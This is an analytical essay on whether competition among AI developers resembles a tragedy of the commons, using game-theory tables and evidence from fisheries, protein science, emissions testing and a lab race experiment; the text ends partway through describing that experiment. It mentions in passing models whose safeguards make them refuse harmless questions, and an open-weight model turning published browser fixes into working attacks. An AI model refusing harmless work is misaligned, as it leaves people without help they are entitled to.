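Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) uses the dollar auction as one of fourteen examples of the same kind of trap. Moloch was a god to whom people sacrificed children. Alexander takes the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and uses it for a system that everyone hates but keeps going. In this trap, one competitor gains an advantage by sacrificing something other than what they are competing for, and the others must make the same sacrifice or lose. Once they all have, their relative positions are about the same as before, but each has lost what it sacrificed.

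For example, parents take second jobs to outbid each other for houses near good schools. Since the other parents do the same, each family gets the house it would have had anyway and spends less time at home. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, a reply to Alexander, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the second income ends up with the owners of the land.

AI companies could sacrifice testing time in this way. If one company cuts its testing from six weeks to four, it gains two weeks on its rival until the rival does the same. Alexander's examples of arms races and of local governments that loosen their rules to attract business also fit AI fairly well. His example of education as a contest for prestige resembles competition over benchmark scores, which a company can raise by training for the test.

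Other examples fit badly. Alexander imagines rats on an island that breed until only those that do nothing but look for food survive, and a factory owner who would go bankrupt by paying decent wages. These examples depend on competition so intense that nobody can make any sacrifice and survive. Economists' model of perfect competition is similar, with many sellers of an identical product, free entry, and prices that fall to the cost of production. But there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and entry is extremely expensive. A developer that tests for two extra weeks may lose sales, but it probably won't go out of business. It may have less room for delay than this suggests if it needs to impress investors every few months. Developers can also negotiate with each other, unlike the cancer cells in another of Alexander's fourteen examples.

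Mowshowitz goes through the list and argues that most of the traps don't end in ruin. For instance, dollar auctions are not common online, and most countries' military budgets are a reasonable share of their economies. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that one or two small changes to the assumptions, such as supposing that people are 95% selfish instead of 100%, would make the conclusions much less gloomy. These replies are good evidence against the idea that competition always destroys everything. They are less useful for the most advanced AI, because Mowshowitz makes an exception for AGI and doubts that people's usual improvised ways of coping would work against it.

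### How much first place is worth

How close AI competition is to zero-sum depends mostly on the prize. It is closer when countries compete for permanent dominance, which they can't all have, than when companies compete for a few months of extra sales in a growing market, where they can all make money.

The argument that winning an AI race would be decisive starts from the possibility that AI systems will design their successors, which will design better ones in turn, so that a small lead grows into a large one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's forecast that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely if AI development continues without a collective slowdown. At ten times the usual pace, a rival three months behind would lack two and a half years' worth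 of normal progress. Some analysts worry that a state with a large enough lead could neutralize an enemy's nuclear deterrent by locating its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building a perfect missile defence.

Others doubt that such an advantage would be usable or would last. Rendall and colleagues cite James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat these approaches even if a superintelligence was behind them. Spies could steal the technology. Even brilliant designs would have to go through procurement and production, which take time.

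So far, leads have been brief. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the top score on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed it on 11 December. Google retook the lead on 19 February 2026, and OpenAI retook it on 5 March. The differences were well within the index's margins of error, so perhaps nobody was clearly ahead.

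The fast followers include developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the time between the release of each model's weights and the release of the first public proprietary model with the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind in December. Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026.

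The lag is longer on some tests. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* measures the lag in hacking and related skills. The forum post *How far behind are open models* reports a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on. The private figure probably better reflects the lag on real work, although some of the private tests may exaggerate it because closed developers had access to them.

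These figures count against the idea that a lead in AI already snowballs, because the lag would then be growing rapidly. There are some signs that it is growing slowly, though they are hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months the following May, and according to the forum post, the gap had been widening since January 2025. Companies may also have stronger unreleased models, as Raschka points out, and past lags would be a poor guide if AI systems began to do most of the research themselves.

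### Racing for a prize that may not exist

A false belief about the value of the prize can be enough to start a race. If both countries in the stag hunt form of the previous section's RAND game, with c = 3, wrongly believe that first place is worth 30 instead of 10, accelerating alone seems to add 7 to a country's expected payoff at a cost of 3. Both therefore accelerate, and each has a true expected payoff of 3, instead of the 6 it would have if neither accelerated. One mistaken country would be enough, because the other would then accelerate too.

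Such beliefs are hard to correct. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that measurements of its capabilities are imprecise, so two governments can look at the same systems and reach different conclusions about who is ahead. Some American officials already talk as if winning the race would be decisive. In 2024, a congressional commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, and President Trump has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they warn the United States against provoking it into doing so.

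### Who collects the bids

The auctioneer in a dollar auction gains at the bidders' expense. In the story that gave the prisoner's dilemma its name, two suspects would get light sentences if both kept quiet, but each confesses to save himself. Their failure to cooperate helps the prosecutor, and also the public if they are guilty. Ødegaard and Zheng give a modern example, the 2006 Netflix Prize, which offered $1 million for an algorithm that improved the company's film recommendations by at least 10%. The sponsor of such a contest benefits from the efforts of all the contestants, including those who win nothing. An arms race usually has no organizer who benefits in this way.

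A price war shows how outsiders can gain from one part of a rivalry and lose from another. Two hypothetical AI companies have 50 customers each. Serving a customer costs $10, including $2 for safety testing.

| | Price | Profit of each company | Customers' total saving | Expected harm to strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price war | $20 | $500 | $0 | $0 |
| Price war with testing | $12 | $100 | $800 | $0 |
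| Price war without testing | $10 | $100 | $1,000 | $500 |

When the price falls to $12, the companies lose $800 between them and their customers gain $800. This is a coordination failure for the companies, but the public has no reason to help them fix it. When the companies drop testing, customers save another $200, but strangers suffer $500 of harm. An agreement to end the price war would protect the strangers but cost customers their whole saving, which is one reason to be wary of cartels. A rule requiring testing would protect the strangers and cost customers only $200.

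A contest that harms its players therefore harms the public only if some of the harm reaches people outside it. Some of the costs of AI competition stay with the companies and their investors, and buyers get much of the benefit. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) called it an exciting time to be a "token consumer" (tokens are the units of text by which developers sell AI use), with companies handing out extra usage to keep customers. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, costs fall by a very large amount once an open model can do a given task, while the best closed models move on to more valuable tasks.

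Buyers can gain from this rivalry whichever side is winning. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a standard index, at 60% of the price. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) found that by the end of October an open-weight model was the best choice at only 3% of price points, down from 41% in June. That decline is bad for developers of open models, but it can still benefit buyers, because a model usually stops being the best choice when a better one appears at the same price.

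The effects of wider access are more mixed. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, describes farmers in East Africa who can diagnose a diseased cassava leaf with a model that runs on a phone without signal. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users. Such attacks put browser users at risk who may never have bought or used an AI model.

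Whether competition makes AI safer depends on who would suffer the harm and whether they could see it coming. In one of Alexander's examples, a coffee plantation has to please its customers until it discovers a pesticide that raises its yield but secretly makes them sick. Competition also won't protect a rare bird on the plantation's land if neither customers nor workers care about it. Similarly, a business will pay more for an AI model that doesn't delete its files, so developers have a reason to compete on that kind of safety. The business has much less reason to pay for a model that is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon. Dario Amodei's hope for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer, is easiest to believe for harms that customers notice.

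A decisive prize would change this, because the public would no longer be in the auctioneer's position. The winner could raise prices or do much worse, since customers and voters would have no rival to turn to. Narrow leads make that less likely and keep prices down, but they may also make the race more dangerous, as they can in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

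## Commons, and who bears the harm

Rivals can also hurt each other by using up something they all depend on. A commons is a resource, such as a pasture or a stretch of sea, that anyone can use and that each user depletes for the others. People who compare AI development to overfishing mean this kind of failure, so we need to know what AI developers are using up and who goes without when it runs out.

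*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) describes a hypothetical pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds, a gain of about +1. The overgrazing it causes is a loss of −1, but all the herdsmen share that loss, so he bears only a fraction of it. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture is bare.

Adding animals to a shared pasture leads to tragedy only if each extra animal does more damage in total than it is worth. Say there are ten herdsmen, and each extra animal brings its owner 1 but does 3 worth of damage, shared equally. A herdsman who adds an animal gains 1 and loses 0.3, but when all ten add one, each gains 1 and loses 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players. Hardin had little faith in appeals to conscience and recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected", such as taxes and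 parking fines.

### The villages that kept their pastures

*Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, Ostrom's Nobel lecture, starts from the point that herdsmen can talk to each other, unlike prisoners whom investigators keep apart. Her team screened more than 500 case studies and analyzed those with enough detail, which covered 44 groups of fishers and 47 irrigation systems. Thirty-three of the fishing groups had informal rules about who could fish where and how, and the other 11 had no organization. Among the irrigation systems, 18 of the 25 run by farmers performed well. Government-run systems did worse, but it is unclear by how much, because the lecture gives their success rate as both 40% and seven out of 12 (58%).

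These cases show that ruin is not inevitable, but they were not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often commons survive. In a later entry for Econlib, an online economics encyclopedia, Hardin himself blamed only an "unmanaged" commons. He described how some English villages protected their pastures by limiting each herdsman to a fixed number of animals, much as catch shares now limit fishers.

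Ostrom looked for specific rules that worked everywhere and gave up. The systems that lasted did have some broader features in common:

- They had clear limits on who could use the resource.
- The people who monitored it were users themselves or answered to the users.
- Penalties started very low and rose for repeat offenders.
- Most of the people affected could help to make the rules.

None of the groups used the grim trigger, the threat of permanent retaliation that can hold the bargain together in the RAND game.

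Ostrom also found that the gloomy predictions come true when people don't know one another and can't communicate. Those conditions don't seem to describe frontier developers, who are few and know each other well. Econlib reports that the Hutterites, a religious community whose colonies share their goods, can rely on shame to keep members honest until a colony approaches 150 people, which is far more than the number of frontier developers.

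But developers might make rules that suit only themselves. In a fishery, the people who make the rules are often most of the people affected. Developers are a tiny minority of the people AI affects, so their rules could have every other feature on Ostrom's list and still leave out nearly everyone with a stake. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* uses "tragedy" to mean a related problem, that those with the most leverage to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, and vice versa.

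### What there is to use up

Public trust is probably the closest thing in AI to a shared stock of fish. If one company's model causes a scandal, people may trust every company less, and all of them may lose customers or face stricter laws. Trust can also recover if nobody abuses it for a while. Developers have a shared reason to protect it, though they could do so by hiding accidents as well as preventing them.

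Another candidate for a commons is society's capacity to adapt. Schools, courts and security teams can cope with only so much change in a year, and every new model uses up some of that capacity. When it runs short, the burden falls on those institutions rather than on the developers. For example, if a company's model makes homework pointless, schools have to rewrite the curriculum.

This is more like pollution, which Hardin described as the commons "in a reverse way", because people put something in instead of taking something out. The incentive is much the same, since polluters bear only part of the harm their waste does, but the victims may not be polluters themselves. Households that all dump waste in the lake they drink from are in a coordination failure together. A factory on a stream, though, may harm people downstream who have no factory of their own and no way to harm its owner in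 return. Hardin noticed that private property, which protects a pasture, makes pollution worse, because the factory's owner thinks he has a right to muddy the stream.

Developers could also be using up the world's chance of avoiding catastrophe. If ten steps each carry a 1% risk, the chance of getting through all ten is about 90%. Unlike fishers, who soon notice emptier nets when they take too much, a developer whose gamble succeeds sees only the profits. act65 adds that AI capability doesn't run out with use, so racing doesn't shrink the prize the way overfishing shrinks a catch.

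Hardin's Econlib entry includes a case that may fit AI better than the pasture does. The US government insured deposits at savings and loan associations, a type of bank. This gave the associations an incentive to make overly risky investments, and when many of them failed, taxpayers covered the losses. Hardin called taxpayers' money the commons. But the associations mainly harmed taxpayers rather than each other, so an agreement among the associations would not have been the obvious remedy.

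### Weak links and best shots

Safety is a shared good, because nobody can keep a safer world to themselves. Economists classify shared goods by how individual contributions combine. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) contrasts the usual case, in which contributions add up, with cases in which only the smallest or the largest contribution counts. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* also includes mutual restraint, in which states agree on what they should not do.

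| Type of good | What the result depends on | Possible example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | All contributions added together | Repairing flaws in widely used software |
| Single best effort | The largest contribution | Discovering and publishing a way to control advanced AI |
| Weakest link | The smallest contribution | Keeping a dangerous capability out of circulation |
| Mutual restraint | Everyone resisting a temptation | Pacing |

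A review of *Why Cooperate?* gives the example of a missile system for diverting an asteroid. One country could build it for everybody, but each may wait for another to pay. Hirshleifer showed that people undersupply these "best-shot" goods the most. The problem is much milder for weakest-link goods, because anyone who contributes too little also lowers the result for themselves. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* confirmed this pattern with human subjects.

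AI safety includes goods of every type. But one careless developer might be enough to cause some of the worst harms. If a single company releases a model that can help people build a weapon, it hardly matters how well the others tested theirs. Preventing such harms is therefore a weakest-link problem. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates this kind of problem with a city wall that is only as good as its lowest point.

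In an invented example based on Varian's model, three developers each decide how many months to test their models, with a minimum of one. The chance of a disaster is 10% divided by the fewest months any developer tests. Each month of testing costs a developer 1 unit, and a disaster would cost each developer 40 units.

If all three test for one month, each expects to lose 4 from disaster and 1 from testing, for a total of 5. At two months, the total is 2 + 2 = 4, and at three it is about 1.3 + 3 = 4.3. Each developer therefore wants to test for two months if the others do too. If the others test for only one, any extra testing is wasted. This is a stag hunt, and an agreement could move the developers from one month to two, halving the risk from 10% to 5%.

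A merged company that kept all three projects would also choose two months, because its costs and losses would both be three times as large. But suppose the public would lose 2,880 in a disaster. Counting everyone's losses, the best choice is ten months, which cuts the risk to 1%. No agreement that served only the developers' interests would get them from two months to ten. Varian proves that identical contributors to a weakest-link good can reach the best outcome without outside pressure, but in that model everyone who benefits also contributes.

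Differences between developers make things worse. If one of the three would lose only 10 in a disaster, that developer prefers to test for one month, and the other two have no reason to test for longer. As Varian shows, the result depends on whoever has the least to gain relative to their costs, and larger groups are less reliable because they are more likely to include someone with little to gain. Careful developers might then do more good by helping the reluctant one than by testing their own models further. If free testing tools cut the reluctant developer's costs to a quarter, it would choose two months.

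The law could also help. Making developers compensate each other for any disaster doesn't work well here, because a developer who expects compensation has less reason to take care. Varian recommends setting a standard of care, which would be ten months in the example, and holding liable only those who fall below it. Liability requires a defendant who can pay and a court that still exists after the disaster, so the standard wouldn't deter anyone from risking extinction unless inspectors enforced it in advance.

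A large enough reward for releasing first turns the weakest-link problem from a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. If one developer cuts testing from two months to one while the others keep testing for two, its expected costs rise from 4 to 5. It still gains by cutting if getting ahead is worth more than 1. Mutual restraint then requires penalties as well as trust.

### Two reasons to take a risk one dislikes

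*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes several AI risks as collective-action problems, because a developer that slows down for safety becomes less competitive while society at large gets the benefit. That description combines two problems, since the developer loses ground to rivals and most of the people it protects are strangers who don't pay it for the protection.

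AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), whose primary author is Katja Grace, distinguishes two reasons people may take a risk they dislike. One is that most of the harm would fall on others. The other is that they think someone else would take the risk anyway, so holding back would prevent little. In one of Grace's examples, a person must decide whether to deploy the largest model so far, which they think has a 1% chance of being the one that threatens humanity. They care a lot about humanity's future, but calling off the project would be a huge blow to their career, and they aren't willing to accept that to avoid a 1% risk.

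Suppose that a step is worth 1 to a developer and adds a 1% chance of a harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 10. If the developer bears 1% of it, it weighs 0.1 against 1 and goes ahead. If rivals would cause most of the risk anyway, so that the developer's step adds only 0.2%, the weight falls to 0.02. Rivalry has made the harm count for a fifth as much, but it hasn't changed the decision. It would do so only if the developer bore a larger share:

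| Share of the harm the developer bears | Weight without rivals | Weight with rivals | Decision, if the gain is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.02 | Goes ahead either way |
| 20% | 2 | 0.4 | Goes ahead only because of rivals |
| 60% | 6 | 1.2 | Holds back either way |

An agreement among developers would change the decision only if the share is between 10% and 50%. Below 10%, the developer is content to go ahead whatever its rivals do, and the conflict is between the developer and the public.

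AI Impacts treats only the belief that someone else would do it as a coordination problem. On Hardin's pasture, harm to others is enough to cause one, because the others are herdsmen who do the same harm in return. Among AI developers, this is true only of the harm they do to each other. If five developers each take a step like this one, each adding 0.2% to the risk and bearing 1% of the harm, together they bear an expected harm of 0.5. The public bears 9.5, whatever the developers gain. If each developer wins new business worth 1, they gain 5 in total and have no reason to regret the step. If they mostly take customers from each other and gain only 0.3 in total, they would all prefer that none of them had taken it.

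### Whether developers share the danger

For the worst harms, 1% may be far too low, because owning shares in a company that caused human extinction would not protect anyone from it. This was the main point in an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum. Sharpe (2025) had argued in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* that people might privately agree that the race is madness, but that nobody wants to urge caution while others pull ahead.

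Matthew Barnett disagreed in the comments on Sharpe's post, drawing on a model by Chad Jones in which a planner weighs faster economic growth against a one-time risk of extinction. Barnett argued that an AI company can't push the harm of extinction onto outsiders, as a factory does when it dumps waste in a river, because the company's engineers and investors would die too. The main benefits, such as higher incomes and medical breakthroughs, would also be widely shared. He concluded that each company already takes much of society's interest into account, so there is no tragedy of the commons. In his view, if companies seem to be racing, it is because they disagree with their critics about the size of the risks and benefits.

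Another commenter replied that each competitor counts only the risk it adds beyond what its rivals would cause. The commenter thought that without competition, most leaders who expect to build AGI would want a year or two for safety testing, but not a permanent ban.

The reply is right that sharing the danger doesn't prevent a tragedy, since Hardin's herdsmen also live off the pasture they ruin. In the example above, suppose the developer bears all of the harm and the step is worth 5 to it. It would hold back if it were alone, because the harm would be 10, but it would go ahead if rivals would cause most of the risk anyway, because its step would add only 2. Later in the exchange, the case against a tragedy became that competition does speed up AI, but perhaps not much beyond the pace people would collectively choose. That is possible, and whether companies lobby for limits on everyone would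 be some evidence about it.

Barnett's argument is weaker on the benefits than on the danger. Suppose everyone would want at least $100,000 to accept a 1% chance of dying. A founder who expects to make $1 billion will accept the risk, while a nurse who expects cheaper medicine worth $5,000 will not. They face the same danger and may agree on every fact. The founder would go ahead even without rivals. Barnett points to the billions of dollars in equity that companies would lose in a catastrophe, but that equity also means their owners stand to gain much more than other people do. Developers could also mostly escape many harms short of extinction, such as lost jobs and hacked hospitals.

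The reply also has a limit, because "someone else would do it" is a better excuse for some people than for others. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an economist's essay, points out that a worker who quits an AI company makes a difference only to the extent that they were better than their replacement. One reader asked whether a chief executive who wants to survive could reason the same way, given how much control they have over the company's resources. If a leading developer sets the pace for everyone else, its decisions could add much more than a fifth of the risk.

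At the opposite extreme, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) claims that a shared catastrophe cancels out of each player's decision, so players race however terrible it would be. This holds only if a player's choice doesn't affect the chance of catastrophe. The RAND game makes a similar assumption when a country expects its rival to accelerate. If a step adds even 0.2 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, a developer that gains 1 from taking it would hold back once its own losses in a catastrophe exceeded 500.

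### Giving humanity a payoff

act65 brings the bystanders into the game by adding a third number to each cell. The numbers rank outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) for player A, player B and humanity, in that order. Humanity has a payoff but no move. This is the long-run game for overfishing:

| Overfishing | B fishes sustainably | B overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| A fishes sustainably | 4, 4, 4 | 1, 3, 2 |
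| A overfishes | 3, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 1 |

And this is the game for AGI:

| AGI | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3, 4 | 1, 4, 2 |
| A defects | 4, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 1 |

In the fishery, mutual cooperation is the best outcome for everybody. With AGI, mutual cooperation is best for humanity, but each developer would do even better by being the only one to defect. act65 concludes that the conflict between developers and humanity is built into the game.

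The AGI table shows less of a conflict than that. The developers' numbers are those of an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and they match act65's own table for overfishing in the short run. Both developers prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and so does humanity. A treaty that bound the two developers would therefore give humanity its favorite outcome. To show a conflict that a treaty would not resolve, we have to swap the developers' payoffs for cooperating together and defecting together:

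| AGI as a deadlock | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2, 4 | 1, 4, 2 |
| A defects | 4, 1, 2 | 3, 3, 1 |

Now the developers would refuse the treaty that humanity most wants. Humanity's numbers are the same in both AGI tables, so we can't use what the public wants to determine which table is right.

act65 grants that the game becomes a stag hunt if developers come to believe that a lone racer would probably lose control of AGI, much as Katzke and Futerman argue.

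### Five conditions

Ali Dasdan makes the boldest claim for the analogy in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, which holds that many human failures have an identical structure. Dasdan calls them structural tragedies and gives five conditions, all of them necessary:

1. There are several independent players, and none can solve the problem alone.
2. Each player chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, and seeking an advantage hurts the others.
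3. Seeking an advantage pays better whatever the others do.
4. Every player would prefer universal restraint to universal advantage-seeking.
5. Something prevents enforcement, such as the lack of an authority or of any way to check compliance.

Dasdan finds that ten cases meet all five, including overgrazed pastures, hockey players who go without helmets, long working hours and AI. At least one of the ten, the bank run, doesn't belong. In a bank run, savers rush to withdraw their money before the bank runs out. But a saver who expects the others to stay calm does well to leave the money in the bank, so whether withdrawing is the better choice depends on what the others do. That makes a bank run a stag hunt, and deposit insurance can stop a run by reassuring savers.

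AI has several independent developers, and they can hurt each other by speeding up, although speed is a matter of degree rather than a choice between two options. Enforcement is harder to judge. *The Tragedy of Productivity* calls AI development fundamentally unverifiable because it happens in software, but Katzke and Futerman think satellites could spot the data centers.

For AI to be a tragedy in Dasdan's sense, racing must be each player's best choice whatever the others do, yet all of them must prefer that everyone hold back. These conditions are hard to meet together. Dasdan grants that a company that expects to win might prefer the race, but argues that a hasty winner would probably lose control of its AI and end up worse off than if it had not won. In that case a company would also be worse off racing alone, so racing would not always be its best choice. With its earlier numbers, the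 RAND game meets both conditions only if the harm from a riskier AGI is between 0 and 2. At zero, two countries that both accelerate are no worse off than two that both hold back, and above 2, a country is no longer better off racing alone. By the same reasoning, AI is a tragedy in Dasdan's sense only if the players think the danger is large enough to make them prefer that everyone hold back, but too small to deter them from racing alone.

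Dasdan concedes that developers may discount the danger, but argues that they would still waste money on duplicated research and bidding wars for staff. Bidding wars do, however, benefit the staff. The paper calculates a "Tragedy Index" of about 3,981 if developers take the danger seriously and about 1,000 if they don't. That precision is hard to justify, because the inputs are judgments about how intense each condition is.

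All five conditions concern the players, so meeting them all would not show how the game affects anyone else. A price war can meet every condition while benefiting buyers, and a deadlock between two reckless developers would fail the fourth even if it endangered the public.

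## Whether competition makes people cut safety

Every version of the argument so far relies on the assumption that rivalry makes people less careful. But a careless company with many rivals might have been just as careless without them. To test the assumption, we have to compare people who do the same work under more and less rivalry.

That comparison is hard to make for AI developers, but economists have made it for fishers, scientists and garages. Other researchers have had volunteers and language models play out an AI race.

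### Fishers who no longer had to race

Many fisheries used to have one catch limit for the whole fleet, and the season closed when the fleet reached it. The limit protected the fish, but crews had to hurry because other boats would take whatever they left. Catch shares keep the overall limit and divide it among the boats in advance. A crew with its own share can wait out a storm and still catch the same amount.

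Catch shares are about as close as the real world gets to the single-developer test, because they mostly end the race for fish while the sea and most of the fishers stay the same.

*Slowing the race to fish* (Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, 2017) tested whether catch shares end the race by comparing 39 US fisheries that adopted them with similar fisheries that did not. On average, boats with catch shares took about a month longer to land 80% of the year's catch, according to Birkenbach's *New evidence that catch shares slow the "race to fish"*. The season got shorter in a few fisheries, mostly for cheap species that boats catch alongside valuable ones. Fishers may have caught the cheap species faster to leave more time for the valuable ones.

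A longer season makes fishing safer only if boats use the extra time to avoid danger. Pfeiffer and Gratz (2016), in *The effect of rights-based fisheries management on risk taking and fishing safety*, studied how often sablefish boats on the West Coast of the United States went out in high winds. KQED reports that the sablefish season lasted nine days in 1994 and seven months once catch shares arrived in 2001. After the change, the rate of fishing on high-wind days fell by 79%. NOAA Fisheries' *Dangerous Fishing May Be Endangered* (2016) reports that the rate of safety incidents in Coast Guard reports fell by 87%. The 87% figure only compares the years before and after, so better training or equipment may account for some of the drop.

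In a follow-up, *A Safer Catch?*, Pfeiffer, Petesch and Vasan (2022) studied eight fisheries. Where they could, they compared each with a similar fishery whose rules had not changed. The table below combines two of the eight as Gulf reef fish.

| Fishery | Season before, in days | Season after, in days | Rate of trips on high-wind days |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Coast sablefish | 8 | 214 | Fell about 40% |
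| Alaska snow and tanner crab | 16 | 229 | Fell about 44% |
| Alaska red king crab | 4.5 | 93 | No clear change |
| Gulf of Mexico reef fish | 99 (red snapper), 365 (grouper and tilefish) | 365 | Fell about 35% |
| Scallops | 365 | 365 | Fell about 24% |
| Pacific whiting | 161 | 199 | No clear change |
| West Coast groundfish trawl | 365 | 365 | Rose over 50% |

The new estimate for sablefish is about half the old one, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The crab results are weaker evidence because the researchers found no suitable fishery for comparison.

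The groundfish trawlers became less cautious after catch shares were introduced, although they had not been racing much before. Previously, each boat could catch only a certain amount every two months, which spread the fishing over the year. NOAA Fisheries' *Catch Shares Improve Fishing Safety* (2022) explains that under catch shares, boats squeezed their work into a shorter period so that they could join other fisheries as well. They took more risks because it was profitable, although no new rival was pushing them. By analogy, AI developers would still take some risks with the public's safety if the race between them ended.

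Pfeiffer and colleagues also estimated how much expected revenue it took to offset the danger of a windy day. For scallop boats, it was about $2,300 under the original rules. It fell to about $1,500 when boats began competing for a catch limit that reset each quarter, then rose to about $6,000 under catch shares. This is what we would expect if racing leads fishers to value their own safety less. But if that were the whole explanation, the rate of high-wind trips should also have risen while boats were racing for the quarterly limit, and it did not.

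Catch shares changed the race to fish, but they also led many boats to leave. The red king crab fleet shrank from 243 boats to 70. If the most reckless captains left, a fishery could look safer without anyone becoming more careful. But when the researchers looked only at boats that had fished both before and after the change, most of the results were about the same.

Fishers who go out in a storm risk their own lives, yet sablefish crews still took more risks when they had to race. Matthew Barnett expects sharing the danger to keep AI companies careful, but it did not stop these crews. We can't tell from this how fishers would treat a risk to strangers, since a sinking boat mostly endangers its own crew.

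### Scientists who might be scooped

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, but careful work takes longer. The Protein Data Bank, a shared archive, gives every structure objective quality scores. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these scores to test whether scientists rush the work that attracts the most rivals.

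Scientists don't usually know how many rivals they have. Hill and Stein didn't know either, so they used each protein's characteristics to predict how often other papers would cite its structure, reasoning that important proteins attract more teams. Proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60% more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th. Scientists finished their structures more than two months sooner, and the structures' quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

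But important proteins might be harder to work on. To allow for this, Hill and Stein used structures from federally funded groups that aim to cover a wide variety of proteins and care less about publishing first. On unimportant proteins, these groups and other scientists did about equally well. On important ones, the quality of the other scientists' work fell further. Hill and Stein attribute the difference to competition, which they estimate saves about four months and lowers quality by 0.4 standard deviations. The estimate assumes that important proteins are no harder for one group than for the other. It could be too low, because the federally funded groups may also compete a little.

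They also ran an experiment with 309 structural biologists, asking each to imagine having early results for a project. They told a random half that another team was very probably working on the same thing, and the rest that this was very unlikely. Those with a probable rival expected to finish in 11 months, and the others in 17. Yet the first group scored only 3.4% lower on an index of the checks they planned to make. A survey of 8,237 researchers gave similar results in most other fields, although only about one in twelve of those invited took part.

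Scientists with a rival planned to cut their schedules by about a third but their checks by very little. Perhaps they could have worked faster without losing much quality, or perhaps they didn't want to admit which checks they would skip. The archive suggests that the actual loss of quality is large enough to matter. About 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories fall short of a suggested quality cutoff for use in drug design, though competition is only one of the reasons.

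Other teams later redid many of the poor structures and recovered about three quarters of the lost quality. A better structure usually requires a new experiment, and Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. An AI company can also fix a model after releasing it, but that does little good if the first version has already done permanent harm.

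### When customers prefer less care

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Garages with more competitors passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose the customers they failed. This is an association, so other differences between areas with many garages and areas with few could explain part of it. But garages have a clear motive to pass cars that should fail, because the driver wants the certificate and the garage wants to keep the customer, while the pollution affects everyone else.

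Carmakers face a similar temptation. Volkswagen fitted its cars with devices that could detect laboratory tests and change how the cars ran during them. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked fiercer competition among carmakers to more cheating of this kind.

Credit rating agencies also have customers who may want a generous answer, because the company that sells a bond usually pays for its rating. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied the rise of Fitch as a third large agency beside Moody's and Standard & Poor's. As Fitch grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting defaults.

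Competition can also save lives. In 2006, the English National Health Service began letting patients choose between hospitals, while the government kept prices fixed. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) found that patients became less likely to die in areas where hospitals faced more competition, and that their treatment cost no more.

Competition for customers led hospitals to improve safety and garages to compromise it. Patients want to survive their operations, so hospitals attract them by being safer, while drivers want to pass the test, so garages attract them by being less strict. Competition gives customers more of what they choose a supplier for, whether or not that protects anyone else.

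AI companies likewise have more reason to prevent harms that their customers notice, such as deleted files. But customers may prefer less care, as drivers do, if a model's safeguards make it refuse harmless questions that look dangerous.

### An AI race for a few pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested behavior in an AI race more directly. They recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. After the fifth round and each later round, the race had a 20% chance of ending. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

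A winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

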